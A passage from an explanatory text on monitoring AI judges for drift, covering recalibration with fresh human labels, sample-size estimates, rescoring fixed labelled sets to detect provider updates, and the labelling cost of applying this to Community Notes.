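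One successful check isn't enough, because the texts can change while the rater stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement "judge drift" and reports that repeatedly adjusting the judge's prompt can restore performance. The best timing for these adjustments depended on the judge model and the cost. A sensible minimum is to label a fresh sample after each round of training and after any change to the writing model, the filters or the judge's prompt, with regular checks in between.

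Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing whether human labels still match the calibrated scores on average in each fresh sample. If they don't, the developer should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute scores. In their own test, the old calibration worked for three new configurations but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 points. Smaller changes take more labels to detect. If the average gap between labels and scores was −0.10 on the original 400 items and has grown to −0.20, about 180 new labels give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

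The old labelled items are still useful for finding out what changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which the judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since neither the items nor their labels change, a shift in these scores must come from the judge, perhaps after an unannounced update by its provider. Stable scores don't show that the judge is still accurate on new texts, so this check can't replace fresh labels. Frequent checks also need a statistical test designed for repeated use, because a separate test at the usual 5% level every week would produce two or three false alarms a year.

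Applying this to Community Notes would require about ten ratings for each labeled note. A new sample of 180 notes would therefore need at least 1,800 ratings, from contributors on both sides of the viewpoint scale.
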